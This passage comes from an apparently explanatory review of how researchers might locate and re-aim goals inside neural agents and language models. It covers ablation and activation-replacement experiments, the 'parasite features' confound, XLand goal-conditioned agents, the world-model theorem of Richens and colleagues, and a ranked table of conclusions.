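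In an extended version of the circuit, the same edit had the intended effect when a contextual value was below 0.75. Above 0.75, it produced a third, unrelated class. Without the edit, the context could not produce that class until the value reached 1. An agent could similarly behave well after an ablation in every maze the researchers tried and still fail in another. No finite set of tests can rule this out, but researchers can reduce the risk by keeping the altered activity close to its normal range and reporting how far it departs from that range.

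### Replacing the goal as well as removing it

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Causal Abstraction* that ablation can help determine whether a network uses a concept but does not describe how. They developed a theory of when a simple causal diagram correctly describes a complicated network. The diagram for an ablation experiment needs only three variables: the input, the output and a switch that is on when the researchers have ablated part of the network. In the coin example, none of these variables can take the values "coin" and "gem".

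Researchers could test a more detailed diagram by replacing the activity of the X units. They would record this activity while the agent pursues gems and copy it into trials in which the agent would normally choose coins. If the units hold the goal, the agent should choose coins in about 10 per cent of free trials and gems in about 90, and still succeed on about 94 per cent of assigned goals. Copying activity in the other direction should turn a gem collector into a coin collector.

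Sen Sharma and colleagues made a replacement of this kind. Their prompts listed two to four operations for a program to perform, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. They recorded the outputs of the 122 heads just before the model wrote one of these operations in Python. They then added this activity to a run in which the model was writing C++, and it wrote the recorded operation in C++ in up to 96 per cent of cases. The two languages express the operation with different tokens, so the heads cannot have been replaying a fixed sequence of output, unlike the robot arm, which repeated a recorded path and grasped nothing.

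This result still does not establish the first half of the dissociation. Another language model judged the results and accepted partial versions of the operation, so the model may have written worse code than before despite the 96 per cent figure. The next operation in a list is also much narrower than an outcome that an agent seeks across many situations.

The same study suggests that replacing a goal once may not be enough, because the model seems to reread the task description as it works instead of carrying the goal forward from one token to the next. In another experiment, the researchers changed what 250 heads read from the task description and kept the change in place for every later token. The model switched to the other operation about 94 per cent of the time. A brief edit might lose its effect once the model read the description again.

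Successful replacement can also be misleading. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model with an extra neuron that registers whether a sentence is about a man or a woman, but that no other part of the model uses. A separate direction determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. Suppose the gender neuron is −2 for a man and 2 for a woman, and the number direction is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The two values then add up to −3 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman".

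Suppose a researcher treats this sum as one feature and copies it from "the woman" to "the man". The edit raises the sum by 4, split equally between the two directions, so the number direction rises from −1 to 1 and the model writes "are" instead of "is". The model never uses gender to choose between singular and plural verbs, but the edit makes it look as if it does. Sutter and colleagues found such features in trained language models, in a grammatical agreement task and a two-digit addition task.

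A search for a goal could make the same mistake. It might combine a direction that varies with the object named in the instruction with another that makes the agent turn left. If the gems in the test mazes were usually on the left, copying the combination would appear to give the agent a new goal. Moving the gems to the right would reveal the error, because the agent would still turn left.

### Networks that receive their goal as input

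All these tests are easier to interpret when researchers know what the agent is supposed to pursue. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world where each agent observes a description of its goal at every step. The goals combine simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, and the agent earns reward whenever the conditions are met. Agents also played games they had not trained on, including hide and seek and capture the flag.

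Researchers could use such agents to vary the goal while keeping the world the same, or the reverse. They could check whether ablation Y impairs the pursuit of every goal about equally, as it should if it damages a general skill. They could also use Everitt and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness to adjust for skill.

Redirecting these agents with an edit close to the input would prove very little. Changing the description already sends a trained agent after something else, so such an edit would work in almost any network that follows instructions. Testing edits deeper in the network would be more informative, because the goal may have mixed with information about walls and objects there.

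A supplied goal is most useful for checking the method. If a search cannot find a goal that researchers know is there, then the same search finding no goal in another network means little. But success would not show that the method also works for goals that training has built into the weights. For example, the CoinRun agent that ran to the right had no input specifying that behavior. To test this, researchers would need to train more agents, with similar skills but different built-in preferences, and repeat the whole experiment on them.

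### Why the world-model theorem does not locate goals

A mathematical result about capable agents may seem to offer a shortcut. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue many goals, each a sequence of up to $n$ steps. Its probability of success is always at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible. They prove that its choices contain enough information to estimate the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

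$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If $P$ is 0.5, $\delta$ is 0.1 and $n$ is 101, the estimate is within about 7.5 percentage points of the truth. The method offers the agent choices between two goals. For example, one might require a slippery step to succeed more than 60 times in 100, and the other 60 times or fewer. A competent agent picks the goal that is more likely to be met, and repeating the choice with different cutoffs narrows down the probability that the step succeeds.

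In the theorem, Richens and colleagues take the agent's goals as given and use them, along with its behaviour, to infer a world model. Planning instead uses a world model and a goal to choose actions, while inverse reinforcement learning uses behaviour and a world model to infer a goal. Because their method uses only the agent's choices, it gives the same answer for any two networks that choose alike, whether they store a goal separately or act on a mix of habits. They make clear that the proof shows that information about the world exists in the agent, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

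Later papers disagree somewhat about how far the result extends. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that act partly at random and to worlds they can only partly observe, though the goals still refer to the true state of the world. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) finds that when agents cannot see everything, competence does not guarantee that one can recover the true probabilities without further assumptions. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that if an agent is not competent at some of the goals within its reach, more than one world model may fit its behaviour. All three concern what an agent's behaviour reveals about its world, so none helps to find its goal.

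The theorem lends some support to the idea of a general engine, because an agent that can pursue many goals must have knowledge that is useful for all of them. But that knowledge could still be in the same part of the network as whatever selects the goal. An agent trained for a single purpose, such as the CoinRun agent, may not meet the theorem's conditions.

### Five conclusions in order of strength

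The experiment could support several conclusions, which run here from weakest to strongest:

| Conclusion | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Causal involvement | Changing a part reliably changes what the agent pursues |
| Selective involvement | The change affects pursuit much more than skill, over a range of doses, and matched random changes do not |
| Two processes | The scores form a pattern that one varying quantity could not produce |
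| Separable parts | A second part has the opposite effect, and large changes to either part still spare the other function on new tasks |
| A part that can be re-aimed | Replacing the part's activity makes the agent pursue any of several chosen goals as skilfully as before, in new situations |

The conclusions are ordered by how much we would learn about the network from each, but we may find evidence for a later one first. If the invented scores were reliable, they would support the existence of two processes. But without random ablations for comparison, they wouldn't show that X is special, because removing almost any units might disturb the agent's preferences. The C++ experiment provides some evidence for the last conclusion, although nobody has tested whether a different ablation would make the same model pursue the same operation badly.

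Two processes can share most of their machinery, so more evidence is needed to show that they have separable parts. Researchers could test for sharing by making both ablations at once. If X and Y affect separate parts, the agent should choose coins in about 50 per cent of free trials and succeed on about 40 per cent of assigned goals. A much lower success rate would suggest that each part had been compensating for the loss of the other. Researchers should also check that the spared skills include some closely related to the goal.

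Even if a part is separable, adjusting it may not give the agent a new goal. A heating system's fuse and thermostat are both separate from its boiler, and removing either one can change the temperature of a house, but only the thermostat has other settings. Ablation X might have removed something like a fuse, which the agent needs in order to prefer coins but which can't be set to another goal. To show that the part is more like a thermostat, a research team would have to name the new goals in advance, put the objects in unfamiliar places and check that the agent pursued each new goal for as long as it had pursued the old one.
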